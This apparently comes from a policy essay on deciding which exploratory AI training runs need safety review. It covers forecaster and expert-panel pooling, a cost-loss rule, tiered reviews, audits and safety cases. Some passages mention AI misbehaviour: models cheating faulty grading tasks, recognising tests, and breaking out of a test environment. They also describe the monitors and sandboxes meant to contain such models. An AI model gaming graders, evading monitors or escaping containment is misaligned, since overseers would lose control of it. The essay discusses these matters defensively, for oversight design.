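Suppose two experts answer ten questions. For the first, one true answer falls in the expert's lowest interval, four in each middle one and one in the highest, which gives a calibration score of about 0.83. The second is overconfident. Three true answers fall in each outer interval and two in each middle one, which gives a score of about 0.002. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that experts can't gain influence by giving uselessly wide ones. He also drops experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff. The second expert would have almost no influence, however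 confident they sounded in the discussion.

An AI company can write many test questions about old experiments whose results the panellists have not seen, but skill at these questions may not carry over to a new kind of run. Cooke and his colleagues have generally found that weighting experts by their performance on test questions works better than weighting them equally. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, has questioned how much of this advantage remains on questions that were not used to set the weights. A developer with few scored forecasts should probably start with equal weights and change them only when the experts' forecasting records support it.

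### Pooling the estimates

Suppose three panellists put the chance that a run will cross a capability threshold at 2%, 10% and 40%, and the company reviews any run with a chance of 15% or more. The run needs a review if the company uses the mean, which is about 17%, but not if it uses the median, which is 10%. A third method converts each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), takes the cube root of the product of the three odds, and converts the result back to a probability. This gives about 10%, which is also below 15%. All three methods are respectable, and the choice between them decides whether this run gets a review.

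The table shows what happens when one panellist gives a more extreme answer.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Pooled odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 10%, 40% | 17% | 10% | 10% |
| 2%, 10%, 90% | 34% | 10% | 21% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 40% | 17% | 10% | 2% |

The median does not change when the most worried panellist moves from 40% to 90%, even if that person is the only one who understands the new method. Pooled odds do change, but they are also very sensitive to tiny estimates, so one careless answer of 0.01% cuts the result from 10% to 2%. The mean barely moves in that case, and it also makes sense when panellists hold rival theories about the run and nobody can tell which is right.

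The mean seems the best choice for deciding whether to hold a review, since missing a dangerous run does far more harm than holding a needless review. It does cause more needless reviews, and one person on a panel of three can force a review by saying 50%. This is much harder on the panel described above, which pools six estimates. If five people say zero, the sixth has to say at least 90% to bring the mean up to 15%. A lone worried panellist might still be right, so the reviewers should see the individual estimates as well as the pooled one. The developer also has to choose the pooling rule before it collects any estimates, because otherwise somebody who wants the run to start can pick the median afterwards.

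Pooling forecasts usually improves accuracy. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 domain experts and superforecasters, and later scored the 38 questions whose answers had become known. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual forecast.

### The record on AI

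For *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind built tests of skills such as hacking and self-proliferation, and had professional forecasters estimate when models would reach high scores on them. This is close to a reviewer's question, and using the developer's own tests makes the forecasts easy to score. However, reviewers can't use a date for the whole field to tell which of this month's experiments will reach those scores, so a review panel would need to ask about the particular run.

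Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. On four AI questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts had given them 24.6%. The biggest surprise was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.

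Specialists in biology made a similar mistake about a test in their own field. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most participants expected that AI would not match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had matched a top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. A developer that had relied on the panel's forecast to schedule its safeguards would have been at least five years late.

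Forecasts for 2025 were better, at least for benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores predictions by 421 people, many of whom were early in AI careers and expected rapid progress. Their median forecast was almost exact for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% actual), and for a test of open-ended machine learning research. It was too high for a benchmark of software repairs (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and much too low for Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity tasks (62% forecast, 82% actual).

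The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which is very close to the question a review panel would face. They put the probability at 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. A single event can't prove that 30% was a bad estimate, but Epoch AI found that respondents consistently erred in their reasoning by not expecting models to give non-experts meaningful help. A question about OpenAI's persuasion rating could not be resolved because OpenAI removed the category during the year. A developer that revises its thresholds midway through a run could make its own forecasting questions unanswerable in the same way.

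In a spring 2026 survey, LEAP participants predicted the length of the longest software tasks that any model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports. More than four-fifths of the growth that experts had predicted for the rest of the year had already happened.

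Panels can also overestimate, so a developer can't correct their estimates simply by raising them. In a laboratory trial, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three biology tasks relevant to rebuilding a virus, some with internet access only and some with language models as well. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with language models would complete all three tasks, but only 5.2% did. Among those with internet access only, 6.6% did, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

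Forecasters underestimated how quickly test scores would rise and overestimated how much the models would help beginners in the laboratory. One trial with models from mid-2025 can't establish a general rule, but it suggests that a developer should check a panel's errors separately for each kind of question.

### Converting test scores into risk

A threshold on a test matters only if crossing it makes harm more likely, and several groups have asked experts to estimate how much more likely. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. The experts also thought safeguards would remove most of the added risk. They estimated a risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, falling to 0.4% if AI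 companies protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines expert estimates with historical cases and base rates. It estimates that if AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That increase would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

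If a developer collects these estimates before it has the test result, it can't decide afterward that a high score means little. METR (2025) piloted this approach for AI research, asking 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to predict how much progress would speed up given several hypothetical evaluation results.

The weak point in these forecasts is the step from test results to real-world risk. AI met the condition for the 1.5% estimate in April 2025, yet that summer's laboratory trial found no detectable benefit to novices. When Parry and colleagues told the forecasters about the trial, 26 of the 65 who replied lowered their estimates of outbreak risk, 30 kept them the same and 9 raised them. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small change may be right, since most of the risk might come from better models or more skilled attackers. But nobody can check that judgment without data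 on actual outbreaks, so a developer should use such figures to rank hazards rather than treat them as measured risks.

### Asking the company's own staff

Developers also survey their employees, mainly to find out how close models are to replacing AI researchers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a survey of 16 technical staff about Claude Opus 4.6. The company asked whether the model would have a better than even chance of replacing an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools. None of them thought so. They said the model could not manage a vague task over a week and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

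The result is less reassuring than it looks, because the survey would still have recorded no one in favour if all 16 had put the chance at 40%. That chance would exceed any reasonable threshold for review. Asking each person for a probability would have taken no extra effort. The survey was also about a model that staff were already using, so it could not show what the next run would produce.

Anthropic improved its sample by including people from general research channels and maintenance roles. These respondents estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%. The median was 100%, lower than in earlier surveys of the heaviest users. Heavy users evidently give higher estimates, so a company that changes its sample from one model to the next could mistake the effect of the new sample for a difference between the models.

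By August, Anthropic also had a percentage measure of how well its models could substitute for its researchers. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an internal model called Model 2. On the company's general capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, about a month of progress. Zvi guesses that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic built the model for a narrow purpose. If so, a panel that discussed only general ability would have missed the gain that mattered most.

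### Where panels go wrong

Insiders know the most about a run, but their knowledge often comes from the same source. If five colleagues have all seen the same small trial and each estimates 5%, their estimates amount to little more than one piece of evidence, and no pooling formula can correct for that. Insiders also share an interest in seeing the company's work go ahead. Asking each panellist to list the evidence behind their estimate exposes the overlap, and including outsiders on the panel reduces it.

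The studies support using a mixed panel but don't show which mix is best. Domain experts did better than superforecasters on the AI questions from 2022. On the laboratory trial, superforecasters came closest and virologists, whose median forecast for the group with language models was 40%, did worst, though these differences were noisy. Outsiders also lack unpublished information. Anthropic's engineers, who had worked with Mythos, could probably have improved on the LEAP forecast of task length.

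AI models might eventually replace some of the outside experts. The Forecasting Research Institute announced that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, but Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which draws on comparisons by the forecasting site Metaculus, still ranks professional forecasters ahead of models. For now, a model's estimate is a cheap addition to the experts' estimates, though a developer should be wary of asking a model to assess the run that will train its successor.

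The people who designed a run may underrate its dangers because they want it to start, but they may also overrate what it will achieve because they believe in their method. They can still estimate the score the run would reach if the method works, while others should judge how likely it is to work and whether the safeguards would hold. None of these studies tested whether leaving the designers out of the pool improves the forecasts. A company can find out by tracking the accuracy of their estimates separately.

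Starting from a statistical extrapolation is the most promising way to keep forecasts from lagging behind progress. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did worse than a simple rule that continued the current trend, and even their pooled forecasts did not clearly beat it. Many of those questions concerned slow-moving quantities, which favours such a rule. In the 2025 survey, though, forecasts for Cybench were far off, apparently in part because people reasoned from the difficulty of the tasks without extending the trend. So the coordinator should give every panellist the extrapolated forecast and the latest scores, which may include unpublished ones, and ask for a reason whenever an estimate departs from the extrapolation. Some people in the 2025 survey worked from a software benchmark score of 55% when a newer model had already reached 71.7%.

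Rare events are the hardest problem, because panellists get almost no feedback on them. Suppose a panel assesses many runs, and 2% of them cross a dangerous threshold. A forecaster who always says 2% will have an average Brier score of 0.0196, and one who always says zero will have 0.02. There is a 36% chance that none of 50 runs will cross the threshold, in which case the second forecaster will have a perfect record. The review itself also removes evidence, since the company is most likely to change or cancel the runs that worry the panel most.

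A partial remedy is to add questions about milder events that happen often enough to score, such as whether a model will reach a warning level well below the threshold or try to use a tool that the task did not require. These questions give panellists practice and show who is overconfident, but they may not show whose estimates of catastrophe to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks.

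## Combining the signals into a rule for which runs to review

A forecast or an expert panel can estimate the probability that a run will go wrong, but the developer still has to decide how high that probability must be to justify a review. That threshold depends on how much harm could follow, how much of it a review would prevent, and what the review would cost.

### The basic rule

Weather forecasters use the cost-loss model for decisions of this kind. Protecting against an event costs C whether or not the event happens. Going without protection costs p × L on average, where p is the probability of the event and L is the loss it would cause, so protection is worthwhile when p is greater than C/L. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) applies the model to a system that must either release an answer or send it to a human reviewer. If the chance of a fault is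 30%, a review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss from a faulty answer, but not when it costs 40%.

This version assumes that protection prevents the whole loss. A review of an exploratory run might overlook the danger or recommend a safeguard that fails. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) covers the case in which acting reduces the loss to M, a figure that includes the cost of acting. Acting is then worthwhile when p is greater than C/(L + C − M). If a review costs c and averts a share r of the harm, M equals c + (1 − r) × L, and the condition simplifies to

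p × r × L > c

Here p is the chance of a harmful outcome if the run starts without a review, L is the loss from that outcome, and c includes the cost of delay. If a review costs $200,000 and would avert a fifth of a $100 million loss, the developer should review the run when p is above 1%. The table shows how this threshold changes when one input changes.

| Change | Review when p is above |
|---|---|
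| None (c = $200,000, r = 0.2, L = $100 million) | 1% |
| The review costs $2 million | 10% |
| The review averts 5% of the harm | 4% |
| The review averts 50% of the harm | 0.4% |
| The loss would be $10 million | 10% |
| The loss would be $1 billion | 0.1% |

Delay often makes up most of c. Suppose the reviewers' time costs $30,000 and leaving 1,000 chips idle for three and a half days, at about $2 an hour each, costs the other $170,000. If the team has other work ready for the chips, as Shevlane and colleagues advise, c falls to $30,000 and the line drops to 0.15%.

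The share r is the hardest input to support with data, because a company can't observe the harm that would have followed without a review. It should be higher when the danger comes from something reviewers can easily change, such as an unnecessary network connection, and it is close to zero if they have no power to change or delay the run. The loss L has to include harm to outsiders, and the company should set it centrally for each kind of hazard so that a team can't choose a low figure for its own run.

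To get p from the chance of crossing a capability threshold, the developer has to multiply that chance by the probability that crossing leads to harm, since a model can cross a threshold without harming anyone. The developer also has to consider harms that need no new capability, such as an agent misusing a tool it already knows how to use. If the two kinds of harm would cause separate losses, the developer can calculate p × r × L for each and add the results.

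The rule also assumes that the probabilities are well calibrated. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) states this assumption, and the researchers measured the value of their forecasts at many thresholds rather than adopting the theoretical one for operational use. An AI developer can do something similar with its forecasting record. If harmful outcomes turn out to be three times as common as its panels predicted, it should divide the threshold by three.

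The road-icing study also compares using forecasts with always acting or never acting, whichever is cheaper. The same comparison shows why screening matters. The earlier company runs 1,000 experiments a year, two of them dangerous. If each dangerous run would cause a $100 million loss, reviewing every run would cost $200 million and avert $40 million of harm, which is worse than reviewing none. Reviewing only the 52 runs that screening flags would avert the same $40 million of harm for $10.4 million.

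### Fixed triggers for the largest losses

The formula stops being useful when the possible loss is extremely large. For a loss of $200 billion, the scale that concerns Shevlane and colleagues, the threshold for review falls to one in 200,000 with the same c and r. No panel can reliably tell a chance of one in 20,000 from one in 2 million, yet the rule requires a review in the first case and not in the second. The formula also requires putting a price on tens of thousands of deaths, which many people would refuse to do.

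For such losses, a developer can replace the estimate with a fixed trigger, so that every run with certain features gets a full review, whatever anyone thinks p is. OpenAI proposed such a rule when it called for safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework has a trigger based on results, requiring safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" capability level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

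If a trigger depends on a model's results, people may argue about whether the model has met it. After OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in the summer of 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought the company might already have passed the point at which it had promised in its policy to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. A trigger for prior review works better if it depends on facts in the plan, such as whether the run uses RL with tools on a near-frontier model or is meant to strengthen hazardous biological or hacking skills.

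*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) offers another option for harms that are hard to price. A developer describes a harmful scenario in words and sets a limit on its probability. The paper's example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If a developer allotted all of that risk to 50 risky runs a year, each run could carry about a 0.2% chance of causing the harm, and the developer could fully review any run that might exceed its share. In practice, the share would have to be smaller because models already in use account for some of the risk.

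### The three sources of warning compared

Developers already draw on many kinds of evidence. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* lists model evaluations, outside research, consultation with internal and external experts, experience with deployed models, and investigations of serious incidents. How to combine this evidence is less clear. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum compared thresholds based on compute, capability and risk but left open how developers might use them together.

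| | Compute and checkpoint triggers | Capability forecasts | Expert elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When available | Planned compute at budget approval; checkpoint tests only after training starts | Before the run, once the team has results from older models or small trials | Before the run, once there is a written plan |
| What it misses | New scaffolds, short RL runs, small models with new methods | Dispositions, abilities nobody measures, untried methods | Hazards nobody on the panel imagines; very rare events |
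| Cost | Almost nothing for planned compute; up to about a month for a thorough checkpoint evaluation | Small trials, which may need about 1% of the run's compute | About 20 hours of experts' time for a panel of eight, plus reading |
| How a team could steer it | By splitting a run or understating the efficiency of its methods | By choosing favourable tests, trials or error estimates | Through the briefing, the wording of questions or the choice of panellists |

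Because some of these signals take more effort to obtain than others, it makes sense to check the screening form and planned compute for every run, make forecasts where the team has data, and use the panel only for runs that remain in doubt.

### Combining probabilities

Averaging the signals into one score is a mistake when one of them could not have detected the hazard. For instance, the absence of a compute warning is no evidence that a new scaffold is safe, and counting it as a zero would dilute the other warnings.

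Averaging can also mislead when every signal is a proper probability. Suppose a forecast gives a 0.5% chance that a run will cause harm through a new hacking ability, and a panel gives a 0.7% chance that the model will cause harm by misusing its existing tools. The average is 0.6%, below the 1% line, but the developer wants to know the chance of at least one of these harms. Tammet and colleagues show that this chance equals the larger probability if the less likely event happens only when the other does, and can be as high as the sum if the two never happen together. Here it is between 0.7% and 1.2%, and close to 1.2% if the events are independent.

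The calculation is different when two sources give evidence about the same event. Suppose 0.2% of a company's runs cause harm, and two independent pieces of evidence would each raise the estimate for this run to 0.8%. Averaging the two estimates still gives 0.8%. For independent evidence with a common starting point, Tammet and colleagues multiply the two odds and divide by the odds at the starting point, which gives about 3.1% here. Two warnings can therefore justify a full review together even if each falls below the review threshold. But if both estimates come from the same small trial, the second adds no information, and the estimate should stay at 0.8%.

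Averaging the sources makes sense when they represent rival theories, as the estimates within an expert panel often do. It rarely makes sense for combining a compute trigger, a forecast and a panel, because these mostly detect different things.

Tammet and colleagues found that several combination rules led to the same decisions at a 50% threshold but different decisions at other thresholds. At a 20% threshold, averaging two independent reports raised the average avoidable loss from 0.165 to 0.182 of the loss from a fault. They knew how their simulated pairs of reports were related, but a developer has to guess how its sources overlap. With review thresholds near 1%, the developer should at least record what each number refers to and what evidence it comes from before combining them.

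### Why one signal should lead to a short review

The simplest cautious policy is to hold a full review whenever any signal fires. Suppose a developer has three independent signals, each of which catches 60% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. This policy would flag 94% of dangerous runs and 14% of safe ones. Requiring at least two signals would flag fewer than 1% of safe runs but only 65% of dangerous ones.

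A developer can avoid this choice by adding a cheap second step. Suppose a short review costs $10,000, sends 90% of the dangerous runs it covers to a full review, and clears 90% of the safe ones. The table compares the policies for the company with 1,000 runs, using the basic rule's figures for a full review. The net benefit is the harm averted minus the cost of all reviews.

| Policy | Short reviews | Full reviews | Dangerous runs fully reviewed, on average | Net benefit |
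|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review after any one signal | 0 | 144 | 1.87 of 2 | $8.6 million |
| Full review after two signals | 0 | 9 | 1.30 of 2 | $24.2 million |
| Short review after any one signal, then full review if needed | 144 | 16 | 1.68 of 2 | $29.1 million |

The ranking depends on the size of the loss. If each dangerous run would cause a $1 billion loss, a full review after any one signal has the highest net benefit, about $346 million compared with $332 million for the two-step policy. This is another reason to send the most hazardous kinds of run straight to a full review. The figures assume that the signals are independent. A compute trigger and a scaling forecast both start from planned compute, so they would probably miss many of the same runs, and the true detection rate would be lower than 94%.

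So one signal should be enough for a short review, but usually not for a full one. All other runs go in a register, which makes three tiers.

| Tier | What happens | Which runs |
|---|---|---|
| Register | The team files the screening form and the plan, and starts at once | Runs with no warning of any kind |
| Short review | Someone outside the team reads the plan, questions the researchers, and can set conditions | Any "yes" or "don't know" on the form, any compute trigger, or a p above 0.2% |
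| Full review | Reviewers examine the whole plan before the run starts | Any fixed trigger, a p above 1%, or doubts that the short review can't resolve |

The 0.2% line comes from the same formula. A short review might avert 5% of the harm by itself, for instance by removing a credential the run doesn't need, and $10,000 divided by 5% of $100 million is 0.2%. Strictly, a full review that follows a short one should be judged only on the further harm it averts. If that is 15% rather than 20%, the line for a full review rises from 1% to about 1.3%, which is a small difference compared with the uncertainty in p.

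### Three invented cases

A team wants to train a small model, with 3 billion parameters, on public text and mathematics problems. The model will reason in hidden states instead of writing out its reasoning, will have no tools and will run on an isolated machine. The run needs about 10²² operations, far below any compute trigger. The team forecasts a score of 12 on the hazardous-skills test, whose threshold is 72. Even with a standard deviation of 16 points in the forecast, the chance of crossing the threshold is about 0.01%.

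If every crossing caused a $100 million loss, a short review that averted 5% of the harm would be worth about $500. The review might cost $1,000 for such a small run, so the formula alone would not justify it. But the answer to the form's first question, about unreadable reasoning, is "yes", and the main concern is that the team will scale up the design if it works. The developer should hold one short review for the whole class of small hidden-state models without tools. It can set a ceiling of, say, 10²³ operations and ask the team to measure how well monitors work on these models. Later experiments within those limits need only an entry in the register, which spreads the cost of the review over all of them.

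A company plans a three-week self-play RL run in which a near-frontier model will invent its own programming and networking tasks and solve them with a command line, including overnight. The run adds only 3% to the model's total compute, too little to set off a trigger based on that total, but it uses five times as much RL compute as the last run the company evaluated. Because the method is new, the team uses a wide error estimate for the hazardous-skills score, and its forecast gives a 23% chance of crossing the threshold. The company judges that a crossing would have a 5% chance of leading to harm. A panel estimates a further 1% chance of serious harm from an unplanned action that needs no new ability. If the two risks are independent, the combined p is about 2.1%.

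Delaying such a large run is expensive, so suppose c is $1 million. Reviewers could avert perhaps 40% of the harm by restricting network access. With a loss of $100 million, the review would avert about $860,000 of harm on average, which is less than it costs, so the run could start without one under the formula. With a loss of $1 billion, the review would be worth more than eight times its cost. The decision would therefore depend almost entirely on a guess about how much damage a near-frontier hacking model could do. Under the fixed trigger for RL with tools on such models, the run must wait for a full review regardless of that guess.

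*A many-agent scaffold around a released model.* A team plans to run 200 copies of the company's public model on software problems for a week, with a shared memory, browser access and several company accounts. The run involves no training, so compute triggers do not apply, and the team has no curve for forecasting the effect of 200 agents. The company tested the model thoroughly before release, but only as a single agent. Those results are weak evidence for this run, since OpenAI found that a model's persistence on long tasks gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

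Several answers on the form are "yes", so the run gets a short review. The reviewer estimates that p is between 0.5% and 2%. A full review would leave no chips idle and would cost only $40,000 in staff time, so the threshold for requiring one is 0.2%. Even the low estimate is above that, so the run needs a full review. But the reviewer thinks p would be about 0.1% for a version with ten agents, no company accounts and staff watching. That is below the threshold, so the team can start the smaller version at once and use its logs in the full review of the larger one.

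| Signal | Hidden-state model | Self-play run | Many-agent scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening form | Question 1 | Questions 3, 5, 6 and 10 | Questions 5, 6, 7 and 10 |
| Compute trigger | No | Only if the company counts RL compute separately | Does not apply |
| Capability forecast | About 0.01% chance of crossing | 23% chance of crossing | No usable curve |
| Human estimate of p | Not needed | 1%, for unplanned actions alone | 0.5% to 2% |
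| Fixed trigger | No | Yes | No |
| Decision | One short review for the whole class | Full review before the start | Small version starts; full review of the large one |

### Auditing the runs that screening cleared

A developer can estimate how many dangerous runs its screening misses by auditing a sample of the runs that started with only a register entry. After the runs end, the auditors would read the logs, test the final checkpoint, and compare what happened with the answers on the form. The sample has to be random, and teams should not know in advance which runs are in it.

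Finding no dangerous runs in a sample of cleared runs is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 1% of cleared runs were dangerous, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A developer that finds none in 300 can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. If it finds one, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

If a company clears 950 runs a year, a 1% rate would mean nine or ten missed runs. The limit for that year is slightly lower because the auditors have examined almost a third of the runs, but a clean sample is still compatible with seven dangerous runs among the 950. To show that the long-run rate is below 0.2%, the company would need about 1,500 clean audits, which would take well over a year even if it audited every cleared run.

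These figures also hold only if auditors recognise every dangerous run. If they notice only half of them, 300 clean audits are compatible with a rate near 2%. The company can measure the share they notice by including a few old runs with known problems in the sample and counting how many the auditors find.

Audits are more informative about common faults. If 5% of teams answer a question on the form wrongly, a sample of 300 should contain about 15 wrong answers, enough to show which question needs rewording. The company can also sample more heavily from the runs that came closest to requiring review, as long as it keeps a random group for estimating the overall rate.

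### Delay

The term c in the formula already includes the delays that researchers will object to, so in principle the developer holds a review only when the harm averted outweighs the time lost. In the example with three signals, about 86% of runs start immediately and fewer than 2% wait for a full review.

Developers can also do much of the work early. Campos and colleagues point out that a company can describe its risk scenarios, set its thresholds and predict the safeguards it will need before the full model exists. During training and before deployment, it then only has to take measurements and run an open-ended search for new risks. A class review, like the one for small hidden-state models, uses the same preparation for many experiments.

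The objection still holds when reviews are badly staffed. If a plan waits three weeks for a two-day review, a c based on two days would be far too low. The company should measure c from the day the team submits its plan to the day it gets an answer. If most of that time is spent in the queue, hiring another reviewer may be better than raising the threshold and reviewing fewer runs.

### Splitting and relabelling runs

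Any numerical threshold gives teams a reason to stay just below it. A run with a p of 1.5% needs a full review, but a team could divide it into ten runs with a p of 0.15% each and start all ten with only a register entry, even though the total risk would be about the same. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly warns that thresholds may encourage developers to produce artificially low estimates of risk.

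The company can apply the line to the whole project so that teams can't avoid review by splitting it into smaller runs. Each register entry should name the checkpoint the run starts from, so that the company can trace every model back to the last one it fully reviewed and add up the compute and estimated risk since then. It can group runs without a common checkpoint by team, dataset or purpose. Splitting makes a project safer when the team trains in stages and waits for test results before each new stage. A reviewer can distinguish this from evasion by asking what result would make the team stop.

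Relabelling is harder to catch from the register, because a team may honestly call an RL run an "evaluation" or a new scaffold a "tool test". The triggers should therefore depend on facts the company's systems already record, such as whether a job updates a model's weights or has internet access. Someone outside the team should make the final estimate of p. The company can also plot each year's estimates. If many are at 0.9% and few at 1.1%, people are probably adjusting them to avoid reviews.

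### False precision

The formula produces an exact-looking answer from three or four guesses, and an estimate of p could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Aviation regulators can use numerical limits, such as the US limit cited by Campos and colleagues of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable record. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus in the field and lists how much risk to accept as an open problem.

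*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that risk estimates inform decisions without determining them. When costs are hard to measure, *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (2020) suggests doing this by calculating how large the loss would have to be to justify the precaution. If p is between 0.1% and 3%, and a $200,000 review would avert a fifth of the harm, the break-even loss is between about $33 million and $1 billion. If nobody can describe how the run could cause even $33 million of damage, the reviewers can let it start. If a loss of several billion dollars is plausible, they should hold a full review, even at the lowest value of p. Only runs between these two groups need a better estimate.

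Deciding without numbers would still involve guesses. Campos and colleagues argue that developers who set no explicit risk tolerance still imply one through the safeguards they choose, though most outsiders can't tell what it is. Someone can at least challenge a written estimate and later compare it with what happened. The main danger is that a manager will treat a figure of 0.9% as proof that a run is safe. The company can limit this danger by recording a range for each input and never letting a low estimate override a fixed trigger.

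## What the review examines and who can stop the run

The hypothetical self-play run has to wait for a full review. The team's research plan explains what the team hopes to learn but may not explain why the run is safe, so the reviewers also need a safety case. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a specified activity is acceptably safe.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as a tool from safety-critical industries, where a safety case is usually an argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed using them for training runs. This is harder because the model does not exist yet and will keep changing during the run.

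### What OpenAI asks for

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that its own may not be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unplanned complexity. It wants structured safety documentation now and hopes to raise it to that standard. 卜 describes the guidelines in detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese financial news report, and reports that OpenAI is still putting them into practice internally.

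According to OpenAI's summary, the documentation is required before a frontier RL run continues, while 卜 reports that it is also required before a run starts. A review before the run can rely only on documentation that the team finishes before the start. The guidelines also don't cover many exploratory runs, such as pretraining with a new architecture, small RL experiments and new scaffolds around old models.

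The technical argument has three parts. In the part on training, the team explains why the run is unlikely to teach the model to misbehave. It checks the training data with software and by hand, adjusts the graders, and uses AI agents to find and repair faulty tasks that a model could pass by cheating. It also tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in them. A self-play run has no tasks to check beforehand, so this part of the case rests partly on a promise to sample tasks later, and the reviewers should treat it as weaker evidence.

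The containment part covers the sandbox (the isolated environment where the model runs code) and the research infrastructure around it. OpenAI wants several layers of protection, with testers continuously trying to get through them. It also wants tamper-proof records of what agents do in RL training, evaluations and internal deployment, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

OpenAI wants monitoring systems that catch as many cases of known misbehaviour as possible, which usually means accepting more false alarms. In August, it described detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. It estimated the overhead at roughly 20% of the computation used to run the monitored models. If an exploratory run produces a new kind of misbehaviour that these monitors miss, the tamper-proof records are the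 best chance of finding it afterwards.

A reviewer should check whether the three parts of the case share a weakness. For instance, if a new architecture hides the model's reasoning, the team loses some of its evidence that training went well and some of its ability to monitor the model. The case then depends more on containment than it appears to.

### Dissent, vetoes and responsibility

Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the safety case, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report that the training team has to answer. Because this criticism is an assigned job, an employee doesn't have to volunteer to obstruct a colleague's project. The estimate will be more independent if the dissenter writes it down before seeing the team's figure, for the same reason that expert panels begin with private estimates.

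The case then goes, with the dissent report and the answer to it, to senior leaders, including the head or vice president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) says each of them should be able to veto the run alone. This is a stronger check than the process in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, under which a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

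An individual veto can still fail to stop an unsafe run. A company may choose a more compliant person for a job that carries a veto, and that person might miss problems that a perceptive critic with no formal power would find. Two of the three posts also belong to people who lead research and presumably want it to proceed. The company should put in writing whether the chief executive can overrule a veto, because a veto is only advisory if someone can privately reverse it.

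OpenAI also wants the senior leader in charge of a run to be accountable for its safety case and incident response, and wants performance reviews to reflect this. The person who gains most from the run then has a reason to care about its safety. But if every incident harms the leader's review, the leader also has a reason to classify real alerts as false alarms. Reviews would work better if they penalised concealment and slow responses rather than the number of reported incidents.

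### Suspending a run

OpenAI wants a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert about it within a set time. Under its August procedure, the monitoring system paged the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expected them to pause the activity unless they could conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. A developer needs both rules, because the automatic pause works even when nobody responds, but an engineer can prevent it by acknowledging the alert without resolving it.

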